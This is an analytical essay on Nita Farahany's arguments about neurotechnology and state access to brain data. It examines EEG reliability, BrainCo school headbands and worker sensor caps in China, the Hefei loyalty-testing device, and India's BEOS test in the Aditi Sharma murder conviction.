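# Nita Farahany on government use of brain data

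## What Farahany warns of and how brain activity is measured

Nita Farahany is a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University who works on the ethical and legal consequences of neuroscience. She sat on the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues from 2010 to 2017. Her 2023 book, *The Battle for Your Brain*, is about devices that record or alter activity in the brain or nervous system, known as neurotechnology. She is concerned about what happens to brain data, meaning the recordings and whatever people infer from them.

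Farahany argues that devices that help people understand themselves can also give governments access to their minds, and that the law offers little protection. In the book's introduction, which Macmillan has published online, she writes that she wears a headband that helps her prevent migraines, and she wants other people to have such tools. But she also expects a world of "brain transparency", in which governments and companies can look into minds at will, and she thinks it has begun. Her examples include Chinese train drivers and factory workers who wear brain sensors, police who test suspects' brains, and government research on brain biometrics, which use patterns of brain activity to verify a person's identity.

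Farahany's worry is partly personal, since most of her extended family lives in Iran. In her 2018 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *When technology can read minds, how will we protect our privacy?*, she recalls telephoning relatives in Tehran while the government was suppressing the protests that followed the 2009 presidential election. None of them dared to discuss what was happening. She wished she could have known what they were thinking, but she asks whether the government would have arrested them if it had monitored their brain activity and believed they sympathized with the protesters. This is a thought experiment, and she offers no evidence that Iran collected anybody's brain data. In her scenario, even a mistaken reading could lead to arrests if officials believed it.

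Farahany writes in the introduction that nothing in the US Constitution, state or federal statutes, or treaties gives people "even rudimentary sovereignty over their own brains". That claim is now too strong. *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), an overview on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, lists a constitutional amendment in Chile, a 2024 Colorado law on neural data and a Californian law that followed it. But the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Antonopoulos noted in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* in November 2026.

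She also thinks the public underrates the problem. Her lab at Duke asked people across the United States to rate the sensitivity of 33 kinds of information, and they rated their social security number as the most sensitive, above the thoughts in their minds. Farahany thinks this shows that people do not yet understand or believe what the technology can do. They may also have been rating the harms they could picture, since identity theft is common and the theft of thoughts has not yet happened.

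### How EEG works

Most of the devices in her examples use electroencephalography, or EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, forehead or ear. The electrical discharge from a single firing neuron is far too weak to register outside the head, but when hundreds of thousands of neurons fire together, their discharges add up to an oscillating voltage. Some of it gets through the skull, and the sensors detect a few millionths of a volt.

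Software then sorts the oscillation by frequency, measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Alpha waves, at 8–13 Hz, grow stronger when a person is calm. Faster beta waves go with alertness and stress, and still faster gamma waves with concentration. Slower theta waves go with daydreaming, and delta waves with dreamless sleep. Farahany's own headband uses this method, and an app on her phone plays birdsong when her alpha activity rises.

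To link frequencies of brain activity to mental states, researchers used medical-grade equipment to record people while they were bored, attentive or relaxed, and had software learn the pattern that went with each state, Farahany explained in a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They then looked for the same patterns in recordings from far fewer sensors. Because brains differ, each new user also has to calibrate the device. A "bored" reading therefore means that the signal resembles earlier signals from bored people. In Mindscape's *Nita Farahany on Ethics, Law, and Neurotechnology* (2023), she told the physicist Sean Carroll that the results are inferences from patterns and that even the most sophisticated consumer device "can't literally read your mind".

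The signal is also noisy, because the sensors pick up electrical activity from blinks, muscle twitches and nods along with the brain's. A clinical cap has 128 electrodes, and a technician applies each with gel so that it conducts well. An earbud or headband has 2 to 30 dry electrodes and sits a little differently on every wearer.

Farahany has described the reliability of these measurements somewhat differently in two interviews. She told 80,000 Hours that measuring workers' mental states is "still somewhat of a mess" and that poor recordings can lead an employer to find meaning in noise. In Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), an interview with a retired judge, she called EEG "very reliable" at detecting states such as fatigue and relaxation because newer algorithms can recognise blinks. She gave no error rate in either interview. For a cheap headband on someone who is moving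 about, it is safer to assume that the measurements are unreliable until a maker publishes an error rate.

### States, recognition and words

The cases in her argument depend on inferences of very different ambition, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most modest measurement is of a general state, such as drowsiness or attention. A device records brain activity continuously and turns the signal into a score. SmartCap, an Australian company, sells a headband for hard hats and caps that rates fatigue from 1 to 5, and Farahany says more than 5,000 companies have used it. This kind of recording can show that a pupil's attention dropped, but not what the pupil was thinking about instead.

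Testing for recognition takes a different procedure. An examiner presents a picture or a phrase and looks at the evoked response, the brief, automatic change in the EEG just afterwards. The best known is the P300, named after a rise in voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a person encounters something significant. Farahany described it to the Carnegie Council in March 2023 as a preconscious signal of recognition. In brain fingerprinting, which despite its name does not identify people, police examiners search the case file for details that only the culprit or the investigators should know, show them to the suspect, and check whether the brain responds. An Indian test, BEOS, is claimed to go further and distinguish the memory of doing something from the memory of hearing about it. Even a clear response does not prove guilt, since a witness might recognise the same details, as might a suspect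 who learned them in an earlier interrogation. Farahany is cautious here too. "The science is dubious, but it's happening," she said on NPR, in Connecticut Public's *This law and philosophy professor warns neurotechnology is also a danger*.

Evoked responses can also reveal information without anyone asking for it aloud. Farahany cites an experiment in which researchers put subliminal prompts in a video game and worked out PINs and home addresses from the responses of players wearing headsets. She calls it a proof of concept that other teams need to repeat many times.

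Decoding words is the most ambitious inference and what people usually mean by mind reading. In Farahany's 2023 account, the strongest results came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), in which a person lies inside a large scanner that tracks oxygen in the blood. It measures activity deep in the brain, but slowly. Farahany told 80,000 Hours about a study in which people listened to podcasts and imagined stories while software learned to turn their scans into text. She put its accuracy at over 80% for whole paragraphs and called it "pretty serious mind reading". An editor's note on the transcript qualifies the figure, which is a BERTScore. This measures whether two passages share a meaning, not how many words the software got right. Farahany also said that with EEG it is easier to pick up yes or no, left or right.

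Decoding without surgery has improved since then. In June 2026 Meta published *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, which describes a model called Brain2Qwerty v2. Nine people, each scanned for ten hours, typed 22,000 sentences while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. The model reconstructed the sentences with an average word error rate of 39%, or about four errors for every ten words. The rate for the best participant was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

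This is a real advance, but it is still far from surveillance. The scanner fills a room, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, and the model needs to know exactly when the person presses each key and produces nothing until the typing session is over. People who are only listening are closer to someone under surveillance. For them, *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports a balanced word accuracy of 22.3%, again with MEG and with the timing of every word known in advance. Wearable EEG is weaker still. In a test cited by *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026), software that matched brain recordings to audio had the right answer among its top ten guesses up to 70.7% of the time with MEG and 25.7% with EEG. A government that puts headbands on people today can hope to detect mental states and perhaps recognition, but it cannot expect to decode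 sentences.

### Cognitive liberty

Farahany's remedy is a right to cognitive liberty, which she defines as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. Harvard Gazette's *We should be fighting for our cognitive liberty, says ethics expert* (2023) credits the term to the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire, and Farahany told the Carnegie Council that she thought she had invented it until she came across earlier work. Her own contribution is to build the right from three that human rights law already recognises in some form.

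Under Farahany's proposal, mental privacy would extend the existing right to privacy to brain data and mental states. The treaties already include freedom of thought, but in practice it has mostly meant freedom of religion and belief. She wants it to also protect people from having their thoughts intercepted, manipulated or punished. She would make self-determination, so far a collective political right, an individual right that includes seeing one's own brain data and changing one's own brain, with a brain-stimulation device or a glass of wine, for example.

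She argues that this requires no new treaty. The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, could update its reading of the existing rights in a general comment. The default would then change in practice, and anyone who wanted brain data would have to seek an exception. In Duke Law's *The Battle for Your Brain*, she says that an employer's exception must be narrow and that the data gathered must be in proportion to a legitimate purpose.

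Farahany told 80,000 Hours that mental privacy is "not absolute" and will sometimes yield. She would probably accept a fatigue monitor on a long-haul truck driver if it measured nothing else. She rejected the idea of solving more crimes by hacking into brains, but left open whether to allow it for a suspect who may know about a bomb. She does treat freedom of thought as absolute, but limits it to the actual thoughts and images in a person's mind. This division is awkward because the right without exceptions protects full thoughts, which no wearable device can read, while the fatigue scores and recognition responses that governments can collect seem to fall under mental privacy, where a state may argue for an exception.

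Farahany also prefers rights against misuse to blocking the flow of information. In the TED talk she calls blocking it "a losing battle", and in the book she adds that it could deprive medicine of insights from pooled data. She argues that people should decide who gets their brain data and have legal redress when someone uses it against them, for example at work or in health care. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) makes a similar argument on behalf of researchers.

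This preference is in tension with her default rule, which does restrict the flow. It also works better against companies than against states, since a worker can sue an employer, but Farahany's relatives in Tehran could hardly have sued a government they were afraid to mention on the telephone. She accepts that some governments would violate the right, but argues that norms still restrain people. She points to the worldwide condemnation of a Chinese scientist who edited human embryos, after which she knew of no further reports of the same conduct.

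### The charge of exaggeration

Some readers think Farahany overstates what the technology can do. In *Quick Read for a Quick Overview of an Important Topic*, a reader's review of the book, Ben Waber finds her strongest on law and philosophy but too ready to believe industry and researchers, and too fond of speculation. The book's introduction gives this criticism some support, because she writes there, without qualification, that neurotechnology can tell people whether they are "wired to be conservative or liberal". Wendell Wallach, who interviewed her for the Carnegie Council, made a milder criticism. He suggested to her that the tools are crude and become powerful only when combined with other data, such as what a person clicks on or buys.

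Farahany replied that the book contains little futurism and mostly describes existing devices. She agreed with Wallach that earbuds cannot decode complex thoughts, and doubted that one small sensor in each ear ever would. But she thinks crude readings already matter, because nobody could previously detect boredom, fatigue or a wandering mind from a person's brain, and a company or government can combine these readings with the other data it holds. She also told Duke Law that a classroom headband has a chilling effect on children who are told it monitors their brains, whatever it actually detects.

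That last argument is her strongest because it holds even if the readings are inaccurate. It also applies to the Iranian example, where a false reading could lead to an arrest as easily as a true one. Her appeal to existing devices is weaker. A company selling a headband, or a police force buying one, shows that somebody is collecting brain data, but not that the data reveal what the seller promises, which is the question Waber raises.

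In the book, Farahany cautioned that this was not mind reading, but in Judicature she withdrew the caution, citing new studies that used generative AI. The study she singled out used the language model GPT-1, as did the fMRI experiment she had described to 80,000 Hours. If they are the same study, her change of mind rests largely on results from a hospital scanner, not from any device that schools, factories or police have so far put on people's heads.

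## Headbands in Chinese schools and workplaces

Farahany's best-documented Chinese example is a trial at Xiaoshun Central Primary School in Jinhua, Zhejiang province. In 2019 pupils there wore headbands from BrainCo, which Han Bicheng founded in Massachusetts in 2015 while he was a doctoral student at Harvard. The Wall Street Journal reported on the trial that autumn, and Farahany cited its report in an opinion piece for Fox News in March 2023. She wrote that fifth-graders had to wear the headsets and that the data went to their teachers, parents and "the state".

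Quartz reported that the headband was an EEG device that sent its data to a teacher's computer or a mobile app. Han told the Chinese news site The Paper that it read only some of the brain's signals, which algorithms turned into a level of concentration. Presumably the algorithms used the usual method of comparing the signals with recordings of attentive people, but Han did not explain the calculation or give an error rate. A light on the headband turned red for the highest level of attention and yellow or blue for the others.

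Accounts differ on who saw the scores. A BrainCo spokesperson said that teachers saw only the class average during lessons, according to Sixth Tone's *School Ordered To Ax Brainwave-Detecting Headgear for Students*. But Quartz, drawing on the Journal's report, described a screen that showed pupils' attention levels to the whole class as flying rockets. *School stops using brain monitors for students* (Ma, 2019) reports that, according to the product instructions, the headbands' colours showed teachers and parents whether a student was focused. The spokesperson may have been describing only the teacher's software, but teachers could also see from the lights which students had lost concentration.

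The trial was small, as the school received only 50 headbands in 2018. Quartz reports that they came from BrainCo, while Sixth Tone reports that they came from a former pupil who had invested in the company. BrainCo said that pupils trained with them once or twice a week for at most half an hour, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese parents stop school from using brain-monitoring headbands on their kids* gives the figure as half an hour, twice a week. Farahany told Duke Law that students wore the sensors "during their day in the classroom", which suggests more continuous use. Local education officials said that the pupils had used the headbands willingly and with their parents' consent. Their statement only partly answers her charge of compulsion, since a ten-year-old can't easily refuse a device that the teacher hands out.

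Pupils must have been wearing the headbands by June 2019, and possibly since the donation in 2018. Sixth Tone, citing The Beijing News, dates the start of the trial to September 2019. That cannot be right, because the same article says the Journal's reporters visited in May and the school praised the headbands in a statement in June.

In its June statement the school said the headbands had made lessons more efficient and improved concentration. A teacher told the Journal that pupils who wore them answered questions more loudly, and some pupils credited the headbands with their near-perfect marks. None of these claims comes from a controlled comparison. Other pupils found the headbands uncomfortable and distracting, and one said that at first "it felt like they were controlling us". That remark somewhat supports Farahany's argument about a chilling effect.

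The coverage caused an uproar in China. One hashtag on the social network Weibo drew more than 220 million views, and on October 31, 2019 local education officials ordered the school to stop using the headbands. Parents had asked for this, according to the South China Morning Post. BrainCo replied that people had misinterpreted the Journal's report and that its product was meant to improve concentration, not to monitor brain waves (Zhuang, *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils’ concentration levels*).

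### How far the state was involved

The Jinhua trial is weak evidence of state surveillance. A public school hosted it, but the headbands came from a company and an investor with something to sell, and local officials ended the trial when the public objected. Farahany told Duke Law that the pupils' information went to the state "to make real-time decisions". None of the accounts above describes data going to any public body beyond the school, and Han said that the data stayed on the school's computers. Her statement is true if she counts a public school as the state, but then it means little more than that teachers saw the scores. The officials deserve little credit either, since they stepped in only after the outcry, and Quartz noted that China had no regulation of how anyone collected or used such data.

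BrainCo's finances are a better reason for suspicion. In September 2025 Nardi, Patel and colleagues reported in *The “Harvard” Startup That Became A “Little Dragon” in China*, an investigation for Hunterbrook Media, that China Electronics Corporation had co-led a $15 million investment in BrainCo in 2017, before the Jinhua trial. China Electronics Corporation is a state-owned conglomerate now under US sanctions. By 2024 an investment fund of the Zhejiang provincial government had also invested 200 million yuan, or about $27 million. An affiliated investment firm, Hunterbrook Capital, may trade on Hunterbrook's reporting. Hunterbrook disclosed that the firm held no positions related to the article at publication, but said this could change.

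State money does not show that the state received brain data, although an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies told Hunterbrook that national security law lets the authorities demand any data they need. They could get only what BrainCo keeps, and the company's statements about that conflict. In 2019 Han said that pupils' data never reached the company, but that same year a Chinese market research firm quoted him as saying that BrainCo had EEG data from over 50,000 people, including more than 6,000 students in Latin America. In 2025 a spokesperson told Hunterbrook that the app deletes all EEG data after each use, but a general privacy policy on BrainCo's website listed raw EEG among the data the company collects. The company also denied any military collaboration and called Hunterbrook's report "unsubstantiated speculation".

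The recordings may reveal little. One former BrainCo executive told Hunterbrook that the company was not collecting much data, and called the idea of getting meaningful brain waves from sensors on the head "pseudoscience-y". Farahany disagreed. She said that newer AI can find a signal in what people used to dismiss as noise, including in old recordings if the company kept them in raw form. This is a fair point about storage, because a recording that is harmless now could become revealing later. But better software can only recover what reached the electrodes, and a headband has just a few.

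BrainCo did go back to schools. In China's government procurement database, Nardi and colleagues found a contract for the company to supply headbands for schoolchildren with special needs in Ningxia, a region with a large Muslim minority. The contract, in which the product is called a "cognitive intervention system", came four years after the Jinhua trial. It fits Farahany's argument better than Jinhua does in one respect, because the headbands came through public procurement and not as a gift. But the contract doesn't show what happened in the classroom, and a programme for children with special needs may be closer to therapy than to surveillance.

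By July 2026, BrainCo was among China's most valuable neurotechnology companies, according to *China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery* (Constantin, 2026). The company still makes headbands, along with a sleep aid and bionic hands for amputees.

### Train drivers and factory workers

Farahany's claims about Chinese workers appear to go back to one newspaper article, *‘Forget the Facebook leak’* (Chen 2018), published in the South China Morning Post in April 2018. Chen reported that Chinese employers were putting wireless EEG sensors into safety helmets and uniform hats. The sensors sent their data to computers, which ran algorithms meant to detect depression, anxiety or rage.

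Most of the evidence came from the companies. Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric, a manufacturer, said it used the readings to adjust the pace of production and the timing of breaks. Ningbo Shenyang Logistics built the sensors into virtual reality headsets, mainly for training new staff, and estimated the sensors had added 140 million yuan to its revenue in two years. State Grid Zhejiang Electric Power, which runs the province's electricity network and has about 40,000 employees, made the boldest claim. The official in charge of its programme said the programme had raised profits by about 2 billion yuan ($315 million) since 2014, but refused to give details.

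The central government funded Neuro Cap, a project at Ningbo University that more than a dozen factories and businesses had adopted. Jin Jia, a professor of brain science there, told Chen that when the system gives a warning, the manager asks the worker to take the day off or move to a less critical post. This is probably the source of Farahany's statement that workers are sent home. But Jin was describing a procedure, and Chen did not report that it had happened to any particular worker.

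The claim about train drivers is less well supported. Deayea, a technology company in Shanghai, told Chen that drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed line regularly wore its sensors in the brims of their hats, and that an alarm would sound in the cabin if a driver dozed off. Chen did not quote the railway or any drivers.

Deayea stated on its website that the device was more than 90% accurate for states such as fatigue and loss of attention. Even at 90% accuracy, most drowsiness alarms would be false if drowsiness is rare. Suppose the device checks a driver 1,000 times, the driver is drowsy on 10 of those occasions, and the device is right 90% of the time whether the driver is drowsy or alert. It would catch 9 of the 10 but also raise 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

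Other journalists were sceptical within days. MIT Technology Review's *With brain-scanning hats, China signals it has no interest in workers’ privacy* said the hats probably did not work and called State Grid's profit figure "incredibly doubtful". In The Verge's *Brain-scanning in Chinese factories probably doesn’t work*, Barry Giesbrecht, who directs an attention laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that correcting for blinks and other movements would be much harder with thousands of people at work than in an experiment. He added that EEG can tell whether someone is awake or asleep, but that researchers did not yet know well enough which patterns go with which emotions. The Verge wrongly reported that Zhongheng had used the system on 40,000 workers. That number is State Grid's entire workforce, and Chen did not say how many of them wore sensors.

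Farahany is more careful about factory monitoring than about train drivers, even though the factory claim has more support. In her TED talk, as Amara transcribed it, and five years later in the introduction that Macmillan published, she attributes the factory monitoring to "some news sources" but says flatly that train drivers have to wear the devices. Chen had only a supplier's word that the drivers wore them at all. Farahany also places the monitoring in government-run or government-controlled factories. Chen wrote of government-backed projects, which is a looser connection, and the one clearly state-owned employer in the article distributes electricity. By 2023 Farahany had dropped some of this caution, telling Duke Law, without mentioning news reports, that people had been sent home because of their emotional levels.

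### Fatigue and productivity

Farahany does not object to all of this monitoring. Her example of an acceptable use is SmartCap, the Australian fatigue headband. She told Duke Law that the device should measure only fatigue and that employers should use the score for safety, not to decide whom to hire or fire. Companies already point cameras at truckers' faces for the whole drive, and if she were a trucker, she would rather have her fatigue measured. She told 80,000 Hours that a driver's interest in mental privacy is probably not stronger than society's interest in keeping sleeping drivers off the highway.

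Farahany rejects scoring workers on their attention, for reasons that would hold even if the scores were accurate. She argues that constant attention is not the same as productivity, because people whose minds wander are less stressed and more likely to have big insights. She also argues that monitoring damages trust, makes work feel dehumanising, and gives the employer an advantage in every negotiation. In a scenario from her book, an employee is delighted by the offer of a 2% raise but asks for 10%. The employer sees delight and fear in the employee's brain data and holds firm at 2%, though the company can afford 10%.

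That scenario is invented, but Farahany says a chief executive told her after she presented this material at Davos that his company had tried the technology on more than 1,000 employees and used the results in hiring and firing. She did not name the company.

Farahany supports a third use. An employer might record brain data from about 30 volunteers for a day or a week to learn how to make a workplace safer and less stressful.

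The Chinese cases do not fit these distinctions neatly. Deayea's alarm is close to what Farahany accepts, provided that nobody uses the readings for anything else. Zhongheng's adjustment of breaks resembles the workplace research she supports, except that the company monitored its production workers on the job and Chen did not mention consent. Neuro Cap is the hardest case because Jin also defended it as a safety measure, saying that a highly emotional worker in a key post could endanger others. Farahany would presumably object that the system infers emotions and that managers act on them. According to Giesbrecht, EEG is much better at detecting sleep than anger, which gives Farahany another reason to draw the line there.

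Her distinction is difficult to enforce, however, because an employer can score both fatigue and attention from the same EEG recording. An employer that keeps recordings collected to score fatigue can later use them to score attention. A rule that protected drivers would therefore have to cover storage as well as use, for example by requiring the device to delete each recording as soon as it has produced a fatigue score.

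### Communist messaging

Farahany's most alarming claim about China is that the authorities use EEG to test political loyalty. In The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, she cites "reports in China" of workers who have to wear EEG headsets and have been shown communist messaging. She calls their reactions "powerful evidence that the state can gather against them". She had made vaguer versions of the claim in 2023. She told Duke Law of reports that the technology had been used to probe for adherence to the party, and she wrote in the Fox News piece that Chinese citizens' minds were "purportedly" being probed for loyalty.

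Farahany does not name the reports, but the closest match is a story from 2022. Around July 1, the anniversary of the Chinese Communist Party, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center in Anhui province posted a video about a device for "smart" political education. The centre deleted the post after a public outcry, but Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party* quotes its description, which survived on the Internet Archive. The device combined facial expressions, EEG readings and skin conductivity to judge how well people were concentrating on political education and how far they accepted and had mastered it. In the video, a researcher sits at a screen, takes a test and receives a score.

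The centre is a research institute and was promoting its own invention. *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'* (Huang, 2022) reports that the centre said the software would be used on party members, and that calls and emails asking for comment went unanswered. The only test subjects mentioned in the coverage are 43 party members on the centre's own research team, a detail that Asia Financial took from The Times of London. A sociologist in Anhui told Radio Free Asia that the centre had been measuring the loyalty of members and officials, but the article gives no evidence of use beyond the centre.

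The 43 were employees, so in a narrow sense workers did have their reactions to party messaging recorded. But none of these reports mentions factory workers, compulsory headsets or anyone who suffered for a bad score. The centre's stated purpose was to help organisers improve their teaching. But a device that scored individuals for a teacher could also score them for a disciplinary committee, and the centre boasted of measuring whether people felt grateful to the party. Farahany seems to have merged a 2018 story about factory workers in sensor caps with a 2022 story about party members at a research institute.

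In The Record, Farahany says "there are reports" that the messaging took place, but then describes its value to the state as though the practice were established. Later in the interview she says only that a mind "could be probed" for its response to communist messaging. She described much the same thing to Hunterbrook as a possible scenario, in which the state shows citizens propaganda and silently logs their responses. On the available evidence, the Hunterbrook version is more accurate.

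## The Aditi Sharma case and brain tests in Indian policing

In India, brain data helped send someone to prison for life, a far heavier consequence than any reporters documented in Chinese schools or workplaces. Farahany told 80,000 Hours that India has used brain tests in interrogations "for years". She cites such cases as evidence that governments already use brain data to convict people, though she qualifies the claim with "apparently".

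She also distinguishes these tests from police use of fitness tracker data. A tracker records its wearer's movements all day, and the police ask for the data afterwards. In a brain interrogation, the police create the data themselves by presenting names or details of a crime and recording how the suspect's brain reacts.

The conviction of Aditi Sharma, a 24-year-old business student from Pune, Maharashtra, made the Indian test known abroad.

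### The murder of Udit Bharati

Sharma was engaged to Udit Bharati when she fell in love with another man, Pravin Khandelwal, according to Wooster's case summary, *State of Maharashtra v. Sharma*. She eloped with Khandelwal to Delhi. Prosecutors said that she later returned to Pune, asked Bharati to meet her at a McDonald's and gave him food laced with arsenic (Giridharadas, 2008, *India's Novel Use of Brain Scans in Courts Is Debated*, The New York Times). The food was prasad, sweets that worshippers offer at a temple and then share. Bharati died, and the police charged Sharma and Khandelwal with murder.

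After her arrest, Sharma agreed to take a BEOS test to prove her innocence, according to Prospect's *No kidding* (2009). She took it in Mumbai, and investigators also gave her a polygraph test. Sunny Joseph, the state forensic investigator who interpreted the BEOS results, had previously worked with the test's inventor. He told the court that Sharma had "experiential knowledge" of the murder, meaning that she remembered committing it and had not just heard about it. On June 12, 2008, Judge S. S. Phansalkar-Joshi convicted Sharma and Khandelwal and sentenced both to life in prison. Sharma has maintained that she is innocent.

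Accounts differ on how much the test contributed to the verdict. An article in Prospect describes Sharma as the first person convicted "primarily" on evidence taken from the brain, whereas The Times' *Can A Machine Read Your Mind?* (2009) reports that the verdict rested "in part" on such evidence. The judge accepted Joseph's interpretation and spent nine pages of the ruling defending BEOS, according to Giridharadas. But he also had the polygraph result and the prosecution's evidence that Sharma had possessed the poisoned prasad.

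Khandelwal's conviction is a reason to prefer "in part". Murphy (2008) posted the ruling on a Stanford law blog, in *BEOS ruling from Indian court*, and noted that the prosecution had used BEOS to confirm one defendant's experiential knowledge. Khandelwal received the same sentence as Sharma, apparently without any brain evidence against him, so the judge may have been willing to convict Sharma without it too.

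About a year later the Bombay High Court released both of them on bail. According to Murphy's *Update on Indian BEOS case*, the court suspended Khandelwal's sentence because there was no real evidence that he had joined a conspiracy. It released Sharma because the evidence that she had possessed the poisoned prasad was not compelling and somebody might have planted it. Neither order mentioned BEOS, so the court did not reject the test, though it evidently did not think the result strong enough to keep Sharma in prison.

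Some later accounts confuse Sharma's release on bail with an acquittal. Carnegie Council's *Brain Scan Lie Detection* (2010) calls the release a "reversal". The Prospect article that calls the conviction "primarily" brain-based reports that a court convicted two other people of Bharati's murder, again with BEOS evidence, and that Sharma's conviction was then overturned. This is hard to reconcile with the bail orders, which were based on the weakness of the evidence and not on the discovery of other culprits. Murphy and Rissman's *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020) suggests a likelier origin for the story. It reports that in the six months after Sharma's conviction, the same laboratory provided evidence in the murder convictions of two more people, but it does not connect those people with Bharati. The outcome of Sharma's appeal remains unclear.

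### How BEOS works

The neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan developed BEOS. He had run the clinical psychology department at the National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro Sciences (NIMHANS) in Bangalore. Before the test, investigators turn their theory of the crime into short first-person statements. Sharma's included "I had an affair with Udit", "I got arsenic from the shop" and "The sweets killed Udit". Investigators mix these with neutral statements such as "The sky is blue".

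The suspect then sits with eyes shut, wearing a cap with 32 electrodes, and listens. Sharma listened for an hour and said nothing. Software compares the EEG after the statements about the crime with the EEG after the neutral ones. According to the inventors, certain regions of the brain show measurable changes when a person relives an experience, with its sights and smells, but not when the person merely knows that something happened. If the software finds this pattern after a statement, it reports that the suspect has experiential knowledge of what the statement describes.

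That would be difficult with EEG, which is poor at locating the source of a signal in the brain. The reported results were also very specific. Finding Dulcinea quotes a Times of India report that the test found Sharma had experiential knowledge of "having a plan to murder Udit by giving him arsenic", of buying the arsenic, and of collecting the prasad from a temple.

The finding about a plan should have worried the court more than the other findings. A plan is a past state of mind, and in a murder trial it is central to whether the defendant intended to kill. Murphy and Rissman note that memory-detection research concerns events, such as having seen an object or been in a place. They write that nobody has tried to detect a past mental state directly, and that it is not clear how anyone could.

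### How it differs from brain fingerprinting

Writers often group BEOS with brain fingerprinting, the test promoted by the American researcher Lawrence Farwell. The Times called Sharma's test brain fingerprinting. Mukundan built on work by Farwell and other American scientists, but the two tests have different designs and support different conclusions.

Brain fingerprinting compares the P300, a sign of recognition, across three kinds of words or pictures. "Probes" are details of the crime that an innocent suspect should not know. "Irrelevants" are similar details unrelated to the crime. "Targets" are details the examiner has told the suspect to watch for, so everyone should respond to them. The examiner concludes that the suspect knows the details of the crime if the response to the probes resembles the response to the targets, and that the suspect does not if it resembles the response to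 the irrelevants. The test can also end without a classification, as Afzali, Seren‐Grace and colleagues (2022) explain in *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP‐based technique Brain Fingerprinting*.

Suppose the killer bought the poison at a particular shop and the police have kept the shop's name secret. An examiner could show Sharma that name among the names of five other shops. A P300 response to the correct name would suggest that she knew where the killer had bought the poison, but it would not show how she had learned it.

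Farwell's standards, set out in *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses*, require at least six probes and six targets, and restrict the test to cases with enough information that only the perpetrator and the investigators know. "I bought arsenic" would fail that second requirement once the police had told Sharma what they suspected her of. BEOS has no such safeguard because its statements are the accusation itself, yet its inventors draw the bolder conclusion that the suspect did what the statements describe.

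### What a response to "I bought arsenic" could mean

If Sharma's EEG did change when she heard the statement about buying arsenic, she may have remembered buying it, as the prosecution believed. But an innocent woman in her position would also have had reasons to react.

Sharma had probably heard the accusation before the test. A suspect whom the police have questioned about arsenic will recognise the word and remember the questioning, which was itself a vivid experience. BEOS would have to distinguish the memory of being asked about buying poison from the memory of buying it.

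She might also have pictured the scene, since it is hard to hear "I got arsenic from the shop" without imagining a shop, and imagination can look like memory in a brain recording. International Business Times' *Brains On Trial* describes an experiment by a researcher named Wagner, whose team used brain scans to tell whether people were looking at familiar or unfamiliar faces. Halfway through, the team asked participants to think of a familiar face whenever they saw a new one, and to look at familiar faces as if they were new. The team could then no longer tell from the scans which faces were familiar. The experiment did not use BEOS, and its participants were trying to defeat the test, but an innocent suspect could produce some of the same confusion without trying.

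Fear could also have affected Sharma's brain responses. She was listening to a voice confess to murder on her behalf, in a case that could send her to prison for life, so "The sky is blue" is a poor comparison. A fairer one would be another accusation that was just as frightening but did not match the prosecution's case, such as "I bought cyanide" or "I bought a knife". Even this would work only if she did not already know which poison the police suspected.

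Because of these problems, several positive results do not corroborate one another as several witnesses might. If fear or familiarity caused the response to "I bought arsenic", it would probably also cause a response to "I gave him the sweets mixed with arsenic", so a single error can produce a long list of incriminating responses.

Murphy and Rissman raise a problem that better equipment may not solve. People sometimes come to believe that they did things they only imagined, and repeated questioning can alter a memory. The most advanced research they review suggests that no machine could detect a false memory that a person sincerely believes. If an interrogation persuaded an innocent suspect that she was guilty, even a perfect version of BEOS might indicate that she was.

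### The evidence for the test

An experiment could show whether BEOS can distinguish people who committed an act from people who only heard about it. Researchers would need people who had carried out a mock crime, others who had watched it, and others who had only heard an accusation. Analysts who did not know each person's group would then classify the recordings, and the researchers would publish the number of errors.

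According to Giridharadas, no independent study had validated BEOS when the court convicted Sharma, and no respected scientific journal had reported one. Joseph said that both Mukundan and the state had tested BEOS extensively and that the results were highly reliable, but the court had no published sample size or error rate to check this against. Maharashtra had used the test on about 75 suspects and witnesses since late 2006, but those cases could provide an error rate only if someone independently established who was guilty.

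Outside scientists strongly criticised BEOS. Michael Gazzaniga, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, shared an 18-page promotional dossier about it with a few colleagues and concluded that the work was "shaky at best". J. Peter Rosenfeld of Northwestern University, whose methods Mukundan had drawn on, studied the developers' material and told ReachMD that no peer-reviewed evidence supported it. None of the experts Giridharadas quoted against BEOS had met its inventors. Keith Ashcroft, a British forensic psychologist who had met them, thought the test had "clearly demonstrated its utility" in helping to convict defendants. This is a weak defence, because a false result can also help convict someone.

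Indian scientists reached a similar conclusion to the Americans. A government-commissioned panel headed by the director of NIMHANS, Mukundan's former institute, studied the technology for a year and found it unscientific. The panel said courts should disregard it, according to *India's Judges Overrule Scientists on 'Guilty Brain' Tech* (2008). That article appeared four months after Sharma's conviction, so despite its headline, the judge in Pune may not have known of the panel's findings.

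According to Murphy and Rissman, the developers of BEOS generally answer sceptics by saying that it detects memories, not lies, and so does not deserve the bad reputation of lie detectors. The distinction is real but does not help much here, because a memory test needs a known error rate as much as a lie detector does.

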